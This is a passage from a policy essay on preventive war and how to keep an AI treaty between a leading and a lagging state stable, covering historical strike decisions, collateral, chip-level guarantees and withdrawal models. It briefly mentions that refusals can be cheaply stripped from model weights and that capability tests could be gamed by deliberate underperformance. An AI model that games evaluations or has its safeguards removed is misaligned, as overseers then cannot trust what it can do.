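Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other in a war. The two countries exchanged direct missile strikes in 2024, a year before the Israeli attack, so the case fits the finding about earlier violence. Fuhrmann and Kreps also warned that a strike would be ineffective because Iran's facilities were scattered and possibly hidden. The uncertain damage in 2025 and the return to war eight months later suggest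 their concern was justified.

### Attacks that governments decided against

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. Some American officials and generals wanted to strike before the Soviets could build many more. The expected shift in power was large. NSC-68, a secret policy review from April 1950, warned that the Soviet Union might have 200 bombs by 1954, enough to do enormous damage in a surprise attack.

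But American planners doubted that an attack would work. A 1949 military study estimated that atomic raids on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's industry without forcing it to surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. NSC-68 rejected preventive war for these reasons, and because many Americans would have found it morally repugnant. President Harry Truman rejected it too.

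President John F. Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. His officials considered using Taiwanese saboteurs, and even tactical nuclear weapons, against China's facilities. In 1963, an American envoy asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together, but without success. But a State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the military balance, because American forces would remain vastly superior. It also warned that China could rebuild and that the United States might not know about every site. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided in September not to attack, and China tested a bomb the next month.

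Fuhrmann lists other governments that considered an attack and held back:

| Date | Possible attacker | Target | Attacker's relative strength | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's Dimona reactor | Weaker, as the war that June showed | Israel attacked Egypt first |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China, which already had the bomb | Stronger | The Soviet Union did not attack |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Stronger | The United States declined to help |
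| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan's Kahuta plant | Stronger | India called off one raid at the last minute |
| 1984 | Pakistan | India's nuclear sites | Weaker | Pakistan did not attack |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Stronger | The two countries made a deal |

Fear of retaliation or condemnation influenced several of these decisions, although it had no clear effect in Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics. Indian officials, for example, worried that other countries would condemn them. One possible reason is that a government that backs out at the last moment has still seriously considered an attack. A count that combines such cases with actual attacks would miss fear's effect on the final decision.

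### Why restraint is common

Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, argues that a state's motive for preventive war depends on how fast it expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, and how likely a later war is. A state in rapid decline can have little reason to attack if it doesn't expect a war, as with Britain's decline relative to the United States in the nineteenth century.

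Alliances are a good test, because a new ally can shift power as much as years of economic growth. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, surveyed wars from 1817 to 2007 and found little evidence that states started any of them to prevent an expected alliance. The Truman administration knew in 1949 that the Soviet Union would probably sign a treaty with China, but let it happen. A possible exception is China's attack on Quemoy and other islands in 1954, which many scholars see as a failed attempt to block an alliance between Taiwan and the United States.

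In Benson and Smith's model, the allies can compensate the threatened state in advance for what it will lose. They can also make the alliance weaker or slower to take effect, so that the compensation is enough. In 1990, Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO in return for large loans and other concessions, including limits on NATO troops and time to withdraw Soviet troops.

If the shift is too large for such a bargain, the threatened state has a reason to attack, but it may be too late. For example, if the allies have a 90 percent chance of completing the alliance before the threatened state can respond, it will get an opportunity to stop them only one time in ten. A slower alliance gives the threatened state more time to attack, but also gives the allies more time to make concessions.

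Concessions also help prevent war when power shifts gradually. Kim and Morrow argue that if states can foresee a shift, the rising side will press for changes as it grows and the other side will grant them, so grievances don't build up and cause a major war.

In *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, Fuerst (2010) criticises the usual theory for treating the rising state as passive. In Fuerst's models, a rising state that might provoke an attack often reassures its rival by limiting its own gains or making political promises that it would suffer for breaking. Spending money only to signal good intentions achieves nothing in these models, because it does not reduce the commitment problem. If the shift in power is small relative to the losses an attack would cause, the rising state does not need to reassure its rival and may even demand more.

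Fuerst finds all three kinds of behaviour in history. West Germany reassured France between 1949 and 1955 by accepting limits on its industry and armed forces. Nazi Germany saw that France was unwilling to attack and took advantage of this by sending troops into the Rhineland and annexing the Sudetenland. Egypt, for domestic reasons, did little to reassure Israel between 1952 and 1956, and Israel invaded the Sinai. These cases show that reassurance can matter, but three chosen cases can't show how often it does. France's restraint towards Nazi Germany also shows that restraint by a declining state does not always preserve peace for long.

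In *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow doubted that states often attack just because their chances of winning are about to get worse. Germany stayed at peace in 1905, when it had an unusually good opportunity to attack because Russia had lost a war to Japan and was facing a revolution. It went to war in 1914 with poorer prospects. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, despite its huge lead in nuclear weapons. The 1914 case still gives some support to the idea that states attack to avoid worse odds later, since fear of Russian growth influenced Germany's leaders. But the prospect of worse odds seems to matter most when leaders already expect or want a conflict.

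Large shifts in power may also be rare. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) says that economic shifts that are both large and rapid almost never happen. Rapid progress in AI could make such shifts more common, so the past rate of preventive attacks may understate the future risk.

### Cases that leave no record

As Chadefaux argues, many rising states may have quietly held back to avoid an attack, and historians may never learn there was any danger. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, Debs and Monteiro expect such restraint whenever a rival can see the state arming.

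Suppose that 100 states could start a programme that would make them much stronger, and that 40 of them would be attacked if they did. If 36 of those 40 foresee this and hold back, 64 states go ahead and 4 are attacked. The historical record would then show an attack rate of about 6 percent, though the rate would have been 40 percent if every state had gone ahead. A rising state that took the 6 percent as its own risk could seriously underestimate the danger.

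Under a tool-only treaty, private companies would do much of the work, so the leading state might grow without ever deciding whether the growth was safe. It would behave differently from the cautious states that make the past look peaceful. Nobody knows how many cautious states there were, so there is no reliable way to correct for this bias.

### When the attacker would be the weaker state

The attackers in the Israeli strikes on Iraq and Syria, the invasion of Iraq, and the 2025 and 2026 attacks on Iran were all stronger than their targets and wanted to keep their advantage. A lagging state under a tool-only treaty would be attacking a stronger rival. Fuhrmann notes that weak states often can't destroy an enemy's nuclear programme without help from allies, which makes them less likely to consider attacking. Japan did attack a stronger country in 1941, but Egypt in 1967 and Pakistan in 1984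 considered similar risks and did not take them.

An open attack by the lagging state should therefore be even less likely than the nuclear record suggests, especially if both states have nuclear weapons. The record is weaker evidence about withdrawal, cheating or covert sabotage. It is more relevant to an attack by the leading state on a lagging state that had started a forbidden AI project, because the attacker would be stronger than its target, as Israel and the United States were in the nuclear cases.

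The physical targets would also differ. Iraq's programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each depended on one reactor. Permitted AI tools would be more like Iran's scattered nuclear programme, so an attacker would find it harder to know what it had destroyed.

Obeying the rules might not protect the leader's AI sites either. Osiraq was under international safeguards, and so were the three Iranian sites that American bombers hit in June 2025. Iran had broken the limits of the 2015 deal by then, but the sites were declared and open to inspection. The attackers were worried about what the facilities might later make possible. A lagging state could see a permitted AI laboratory the same way.

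An attack might also end inspections. After the June 2025 attacks on Iran, inspectors could no longer check what had happened to its enriched uranium. Under an AI treaty, an attack on a few data centres could leave each government less certain about what the other still had, and more inclined to assume the worst.

Benson and Smith's explanation for peaceful alliances applies only partly to AI tools. The leading state can copy a finished tool to thousands of computers within days, so a rival that learned of it then would probably be too late to stop it. But while an alliance's enemies can adjust to the new balance once it comes into force, AI tools would keep improving, and each new generation could give the lagging state another reason to act before the next.

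## How to make the leader's restraint believable and slow the shift

In the running example, the two states have 100 to divide, and the leader's chance of winning a war is about to jump from 60 to 75 percent. The leader's best credible offer is worth 33.2 to the lagging state, which could get 36 by fighting. The gap is only 2.8, so a remedy doesn't need to stop the whole shift. It could make the leader less able to exploit its lead, keep the lead from growing as much or as fast, or make an early attack less attractive.

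### Why assurances are hard to believe

Patell and Guest examine how a leader, which they take to be the United States, could limit what it does with its strength. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States could still build AI that made trampling easy, but it would have to convince its rivals that it would not trample them.

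They see this as serving American interests rather than as a favour to China, because a preventive war would hurt the United States too. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable, even though other designs would have been better for winning a nuclear war. Companies build the most advanced American AI, but rivals may see little difference between them and the government. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as evidence of American state power.

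A promise not to trample is too narrow for a tool-only treaty. A leader could keep the promise and still use its growing strength to get better terms in every border or trade dispute, which is what the lagging state fears in Fearon's theory.

Even this narrower promise faces two obstacles. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that an assurance has to restrain a future government far more powerful than the one that gave it. A fine that would hurt today could be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The second is the type shift problem. A government's "type" is how much it would want to exploit a decisive advantage, and this can change after an election or as the advantage comes within reach.

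Their model gives a limit for the type shift problem. If the lagging state would lose *c* by fighting a preventive war and *V* by being trampled, it will hold back only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is no more than *c*/*V*. If *c* is 20 and *V* is 80, the limit is 25 percent. If the leader has a 3 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, the total risk passes that limit in the tenth year. A lagging state that saw only an even chance of the leader ever gaining a decisive advantage could tolerate a 50 percent risk of the leader turning aggressive.

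### Why an aggressive leader would copy a sunk cost

A leader can easily promise restraint without meaning it, so it might try to prove its good intentions by accepting a loss. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which sorts these losses by when the state bears them and whether it can avoid them by behaving well.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
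|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk | At once | None | Money already spent on making AI follow rules |
| Installment | Later | None | Continued funding for the same work |
| Reducible | At once | It gets the cost back | Assets that a third party holds |

Suppose that a preventive war would set the leader back by 10, and that dominating its rival later would be worth 40 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would spend up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would spend up to 50, because avoiding the war also lets it gain the 40 later. An aggressive leader would therefore match any sum a restrained one would spend, so the lagging state can't tell them apart by their spending. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Fuerst's models of rising states gave a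 similar result.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change what the leader wants to do later. With a penalty of more than 40 for trampling, even an aggressive leader does better by holding back, so the lagging state doesn't need to know which type it faces. A large enough penalty would also restrain whoever was in office, which makes the type shift problem less serious than the limit of *c*/*V* suggests. The limit matters when the penalty is too small, or when a later government might value dominance at much more than 40.

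In practice, the penalty for breaking a public promise is probably too small. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing later deals, but a state with a decisive advantage would no longer need those deals. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because ruling as a tyrant is less attractive than leading a prosperous world, but they doubt it would be enough.

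### Assurances Washington could give now

Patell and Guest also suggest a package of weaker measures that need no new technology. Regular diplomacy would let American officials learn whether their assurances were working and whether a rival was considering an attack. The government could appoint military leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. It could also have developers write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave.

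Congress could take more control over the use of force. A president can now begin a limited military operation without its approval, provided they report it within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before significant conflicts, defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. That might not have covered a first strike with AI-enabled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and last only hours. The law on covert action has similar gaps, which a president could use to keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

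These measures could change a lagging state's decision only if its estimate of the risk were slightly above what it could tolerate. If it can tolerate a 25 percent risk, a few credible appointments and a new law might be enough when it estimates the risk at 30 percent, but not when it estimates 60 percent. The measures could also backfire, since a sudden set of rules for AI-derived weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were nearly ready.

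### Systems that cannot attack

A stronger approach is to remove the option of trampling, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The leader could build AI that lacks the dangerous abilities, or AI that has them but refuses to use them against other countries, even if its government orders it to.

Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can often remove its refusals cheaply. A rival would have to verify that the systems it knew about were safe and that there were no secret ones. An AI system that only did useful science might still contribute to a new weapon or help build a successor without the same limits. If developers found a way to pass the limits on to every later generation, somebody could use the same method to make a bad rule permanent.

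A tool-only treaty would provide part of such a guarantee by banning the general systems that could do the most harm. But refusals would be of little use in the narrow tools it permits, because a program that only searches software for flaws can't distinguish a user defending a network from one planning to attack it.

The leader could build the limits into its weapons instead. "Active shields", an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself over a particular country. The locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches are a partial precedent, although they restrict individuals and not the state that owns the weapons.

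Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the leader's arsenal and the rival believed that the leader could not unlock them or build replacements without locks. Both sides would also have reason to deceive the sensors. The leader might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and the rival might hide a real one to keep them locked. Geographical limits seem more practical, because a missile's location is much easier to detect automatically than who started a war.

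Defensive weapons can also be a problem. A missile defence system that fires only at incoming missiles meets the definition of an active shield, but it could still protect a leader from retaliation after an attack with other weapons. The lagging state might therefore fear it more than an ordinary missile. The ABM Treaty was meant to address this problem.

### Collateral and automatic penalties

The leader could also hand over something valuable that it would lose if it attacked. Patell and Guest suggest putting assets in escrow, where an independent third party holds them under agreed conditions. If the leader got the assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Computing power avoids this problem because the leader could keep a large number of AI chips in another country indefinitely and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the leader broke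 its word.

The running example shows how much collateral would be needed. If the leader would lose collateral worth *m* by going to war next period, war would be worth only 67.5 − *m* to it. Its largest credible offer today becomes

1 + 0.99 × (100 − 67.5 + *m*)

and this reaches 36 when *m* is about 2.9. Each period's benefits are worth 1, so the leader would have to risk slightly less than three periods' benefits, and it would lose nothing if it kept the peace.

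The leader might try to take the chips back by force, and if it had an even chance of succeeding, the collateral would have to be about 5.7. Patell and Guest point out that the host could destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, so the leader would need to strike the host and its rival at the same moment.

The power shift problem is harder to solve. Suppose that by next period the leader will be certain to win a war that destroys only 2 percent of the benefits. War will then be worth 98 to it, and the collateral has to be 33.4, or a third of everything the two states have. No government is likely to put that much under another's control. Smaller collateral would also lose its effect if AI made the leader richer, and chips used as collateral quickly become outdated. Patell and Guest propose adding to the collateral over time, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as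 historical artefacts.

Another possibility is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to the leader's military data centres if sensors detect that it has attacked first. But a false alarm or evidence forged by a rival could leave the leader defenceless. An override would reduce that danger but would also let the leader escape the penalty. The leader could also build data centres without the switch.

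Patell and Guest see a precedent in the Iran nuclear deal. If a member reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no country could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September, as designed. But Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran by then, and more than a year later inspectors still could not visit the bombed sites. Even a reliable automatic penalty may be too small to change what governments do.

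Patell and Guest think the United States is currently very unlikely to accept escrow, active shields or automatic penalties, and they say it is far from obvious that it should.

### AI as an enforcer

Advanced AI might eventually give treaties between states an enforcer that both sides trust, which they have always lacked. Governments have sometimes created such an authority over themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government with its own army. Great powers have never trusted an international body with that much power. But two rivals could conceivably train an AI system together, examine it, keep it in joint custody and give it enough control of their weapons to enforce an agreement after power had shifted.

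If such a system were ready today, it would solve the problem in the running example. War is worth 54 to the leader and 36 to the lagging state, so both would gain from a permanent division of 59 and 41. But a system ready one period later would come too late. By then the leader could get 67.5 by fighting and would not sign for less. That would leave the lagging state at most 32.5, less than the 36 it could get by fighting today, so it would already have attacked. The enforcer therefore has to exist before power shifts, and rapid progress in AI could bring the two events closer together in time.

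A tool-only treaty would also make the enforcer harder to build, because a system that could judge violations and command weapons would almost certainly count as general AI. The two governments would need an exception for it, and the engineers who built it would know how to build another. The governments would also need to be confident of how it would behave in a crisis that no test had reproduced, and examining a model's weights can't yet give them that confidence.

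Higher stakes might make governments more willing to negotiate, but they might also cause a war before the negotiations finished. Even a successful agreement would preserve the balance of power that existed on the day it took effect, perhaps forever. A leader that expected to keep growing would want to delay it, and rulers on both sides could write the rules to protect themselves from their own citizens. The idea removes the commitment problem in theory, but it can't be the basis for a treaty that governments might sign in the next few years.

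### Chips that enforce limits

Chips could enforce some agreements without anyone having to judge right and wrong in a war. Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" in *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip would share a sealed, tamper-resistant case with a small security processor. This processor could report what the chip had computed without revealing other information, or block computations that broke agreed rules. According to Patell and Guest, the technology might take several more years to develop.

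Rival governments would each suspect the other of hiding a back door in the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own security processor, with the chip shutting down if the two processors disagreed. Each side could also build the cases for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open.

Inspectors would then closely examine a sample of devices from the factory. If they tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, and just under a 10 percent chance if there were 100. Sampling is therefore better at stopping a large forbidden training run than at stopping the theft of a model, for which one compromised device might be enough.

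The chips could be designed to accept new rules only if all the major powers had signed them, so no government could rewrite the rules alone. Rules could also expire after a few months to make everyone install the latest version. But one of these powers could then threaten to shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of governments, such as a majority, extend the old rules if talks failed.

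States would still have to agree on what to limit. A "balance of power" guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead in AI. A "sovereignty" guarantee would let the leader advance but keep it from building things that threatened others, such as technology that could defeat their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer sovereignty guarantees and lagging states to prefer a balance of power. Lagging states have good reason to, because a sovereignty guarantee covers only the weapons that people can foresee, and by the time somebody invents an unexpected one, the lagging state may be too weak to negotiate about it.

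Both kinds of guarantee would be difficult to apply to narrow tools. The devices would go on specialised AI chips and probably not on consumer ones, but many tools could run on small clusters of ordinary hardware. It would also be hard to detect from a chip whether it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Hardware could be much more useful for enforcing a ban on general systems, or a cap on total computing power, than for identifying which permitted tools were dangerous.

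### Which agreement tempts a defector least

Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model to ask when states would stay in an agreement. They set the value of the agreement to each state at 1 and the value of losing a race at 0. Let *U* be the value of winning the race, *x* the chance that racing ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *q* the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. A state stays as long as

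*U* × (1 − *x*) × *q* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as *q* is below 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56 at the same risk, but it would be 0.75 if the risk were one in three.

Other things being equal, the most stable agreement is therefore the one that gives a defector the smallest advantage. From this, Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement may be safer if everyone can easily leave it. When chips only report what they are doing, a state that detects a violation can start racing at once, so the violator gains little. When chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly found a way around them can race while its rival's chips are still restricted. Enforcement would be better if a violation lasting a few hours could be decisive, but in 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not think this was very plausible.

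The paper acknowledges that its model makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. For a tool-only treaty, a more serious problem is that the model fixes the treaty's value at 1. If the lagging state would have an even chance of winning a race by leaving now, leaving is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.675. If it expects the leader's permitted tools to lower the treaty's average value to 0.6, it will leave, even though it gains no head start and inspectors would notice immediately. Permitted growth alone could also raise the leader's chance of winning above 0.74, which would give the leader a reason to leave. Fast detection would make cheating less attractive without removing either side's reason to leave openly.

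### Caps, ratios and reviews

To deal with permitted growth, a treaty would have to limit the tools themselves. In the running example, the leader's chance of winning must stay below about 72 percent until the next renegotiation. Its odds could therefore rise by a factor of 1.7, from 1.5:1 to about 2.55:1. With the weights from the earlier estimates, its advantage in tools could grow about 2.9-fold if *w* is 0.5, and more than eightfold if *w* is 0.25. Nobody knows the right weight, so a cautious treaty would use the 2.9-fold limit.

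Total computing power is the easiest thing to cap. Governments could do this by tracking chips, without special hardware, and it would stop the leader from running more copies of a tool than its rival could. But it would not stop the software from improving. If the leader's software doubled in efficiency each year relative to its rival's, the leader would have to halve the computing power it gave these tools every year to stay level. After three years, the tools would have an eighth of the computing power they started with. A leader is unlikely to accept that for tools that also support its economy.

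Capping what the tools can do would be more direct. For example, inspectors could test a flaw-finding tool on a set of secret networks and require the leader to withdraw it if it broke into too many. But the leader could make its tools perform badly on purpose, and Aarne and Petrie expect tests that withstand this to be hard to design.

A fixed ratio between the two sides' tools, like the naval ratios, would allow both to grow. But if the leader could advance only when its rival did, the rival could hold the leader back by advancing slowly or hiding its own best work. A ratio of total computing power would be harder to abuse if the treaty also set a minimum that the leader could always keep. Sharing tools with the lagging state would narrow the gap without holding the leader back, but the leader would lose its advantage, and its rival could gain new ways to attack.

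Scheduled reviews do little by themselves to address a gradual shift in power. If the leader's chance of winning will rise by 5 points in each of three periods, it will be stronger at each review than before. The lagging state can foresee this, and by Powell's test it has reason to fight at the start. If the treaty automatically stopped the leader's growth after two of these increases, the total shift would be 0.077, less than the surplus of 0.1, and a deal could hold. The limit would have to apply without a vote, because by then the leader would have a reason to oppose it and the strength to block it.

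The default after a failed review therefore matters a great deal. If limits expire unless both sides renew them, the leader can end them by waiting, but if they continue until both sides agree to relax them, the lagging state keeps its influence. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar "ratchet" for chips, which would begin with strict rules that could only become looser. A ratchet would suit governments that were unsure how dangerous AI was, but it would not protect the lagging state from salami tactics, since each relaxation could be too minor to refuse.

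### Notice periods and penalties

Requiring notice before withdrawal reduces the advantage of leaving first. In Aarne and Petrie's model, if a state could break out by surprise and win 80 percent of the time, leaving would have an expected value of 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, so it would leave. If it had to give enough warning to lower its chance of winning to 65 percent, the expected value would fall to 0.88 and it would stay.

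But a government that plans to cheat won't give notice, so the clause works only if leaving also takes time for physical reasons. A state whose AI chips all enforced the treaty's rules would first have to manufacture unrestricted ones, and others might see it doing so. If it kept large stocks of older chips, it could leave much faster. A treaty that relied on notice would therefore have to count and monitor those chips.

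The length of the notice period also involves a trade-off. Finke's four months would let a rival begin to respond before the withdrawal took effect, and a longer period would give it more time to catch up. But once the leader gave notice, the lagging state would have only until the withdrawal took effect to act from inside the treaty, and a longer period could prolong the resulting crisis. That risk might make the leader hesitate to give notice, which would help the treaty until the leader became strong enough not to worry about it.

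Penalties for breaking the treaty also depend on somebody being willing and able to impose them on the strongest member. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives Washington and Beijing a veto over exceptions to its computing limits, which protects whichever state is behind. If each also had a veto over penalties, the leader could block any against itself. The rule in the Iran deal, under which penalties took effect unless members voted to stop them, would avoid this. But sanctions would hurt the leader only if other members could afford to stop trading with it, and better AI tools might make that more expensive every year.

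### Deny, punish and reassure

A treaty's supporters could try to make an early attack less attractive to the lagging state instead of restraining the leader. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, groups the options into three strategies. A state can protect itself so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more rewarding for its rival.

Protection includes defences, concealment, stronger buildings and networks, and enough spare capacity to recover. The leader pays for most of it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Protection also works poorly when an attacker loses very little by trying. If successful sabotage would gain the lagging state 5 and each attempt would lose it 0.1, an attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 2 percent. Mueller notes that a state could protect itself by destroying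 its rival's weapons first, but this could start the war it wanted to prevent.

A threat to retaliate may be cheaper, but threatening to retaliate in kind is weak against a lagging state, which might gladly lose its own AI industry in exchange for destroying a better one. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and the lagging state may not believe that the leader would start a major war over a damaged data centre. If the leader announces exactly which actions would trigger retaliation, the lagging state can safely do anything slightly milder. The leader also can't retaliate if it can't tell who attacked.

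The leader could reassure its rival through joint research, more openness, or even deliberately leaving some AI sites vulnerable so that the rival could punish bad behaviour. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good conduct. He warns that reputations change slowly and that governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. He advises leaders not to exaggerate AI's military potential, although companies that want investment have an incentive to exaggerate it.

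These strategies can interfere with one another. A state can't make its data centres both as safe as possible and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, and sharing technology may improve the rival's ability to attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one strategy without harming the others, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers. Mazarr similarly recommends restraint, assurance and resilience rather than threats to attack.

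Even harmless-looking protection can shift power further while the leader is putting it in place. If the leader takes a year to protect its networks, the lagging state loses some of its ability to attack during that year, which could make it act sooner. The leader would do best to protect its sites before the treaty begins, while neither side expects a crisis.

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient. They based it on the measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Its goals are to avoid disaster however the race to general AI goes and to leave the US government with as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

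Their advice is for the United States, but it might do more for a treaty if the lagging state followed it. If that state moved its missiles, repaired its networks and built up reserves, the leader would get less of an advantage from its tools. In the running example, holding the leader's chance of winning to 71 percent instead of 75 would be enough to save the deal. These preparations would not require the leader's consent or new inspections, but they would cost money every year, and a poorer state might not be able to keep up with a leader whose tools kept improving.

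### How much each remedy must achieve

The table shows what each remedy would have to do by itself in the running example. The middle column covers the jump to 75 percent. The last column assumes the leader will soon be certain to win a war that destroys only 2 percent of the benefits.

| Remedy | Jump to 75 percent | Decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the leader could secure by fighting next period | From 67.5 to 64.6 | From 98 to 64.6 |
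| Make the leader risk collateral | 2.9 | 33.4 |
| Reduce the lagging state's chance of winning now | From 40 to 36.8 percent | From 40 to 3.3 percent |
| Add to the lagging state's losses from attacking | 2.8 | 33.0 |

Several weak remedies could together be enough against the smaller shift, such as collateral of 1.5 combined with retaliation that does an extra 1.4 of damage to the lagging state. Against a decisive advantage, every remedy has to be more than ten times as strong, so it would be much more practical to stop the leader from gaining that advantage.

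All these figures assume that the leader concedes everything it credibly can. If the leader sets the terms instead, the lagging state will get no more next period than it could by fighting, which is 22.5 after a jump to 75 percent. Waiting is then worth at most 23.3, while attacking now is worth 36. To deter an attack, retaliation would have to take an extra 12.7 from the lagging state. Collateral that the leader loses only by attacking would not help, because the leader could impose its terms without attacking. The treaty would also have to penalise the leader for demanding better terms, and negotiators would find an unfair demand much harder to define than an attack.
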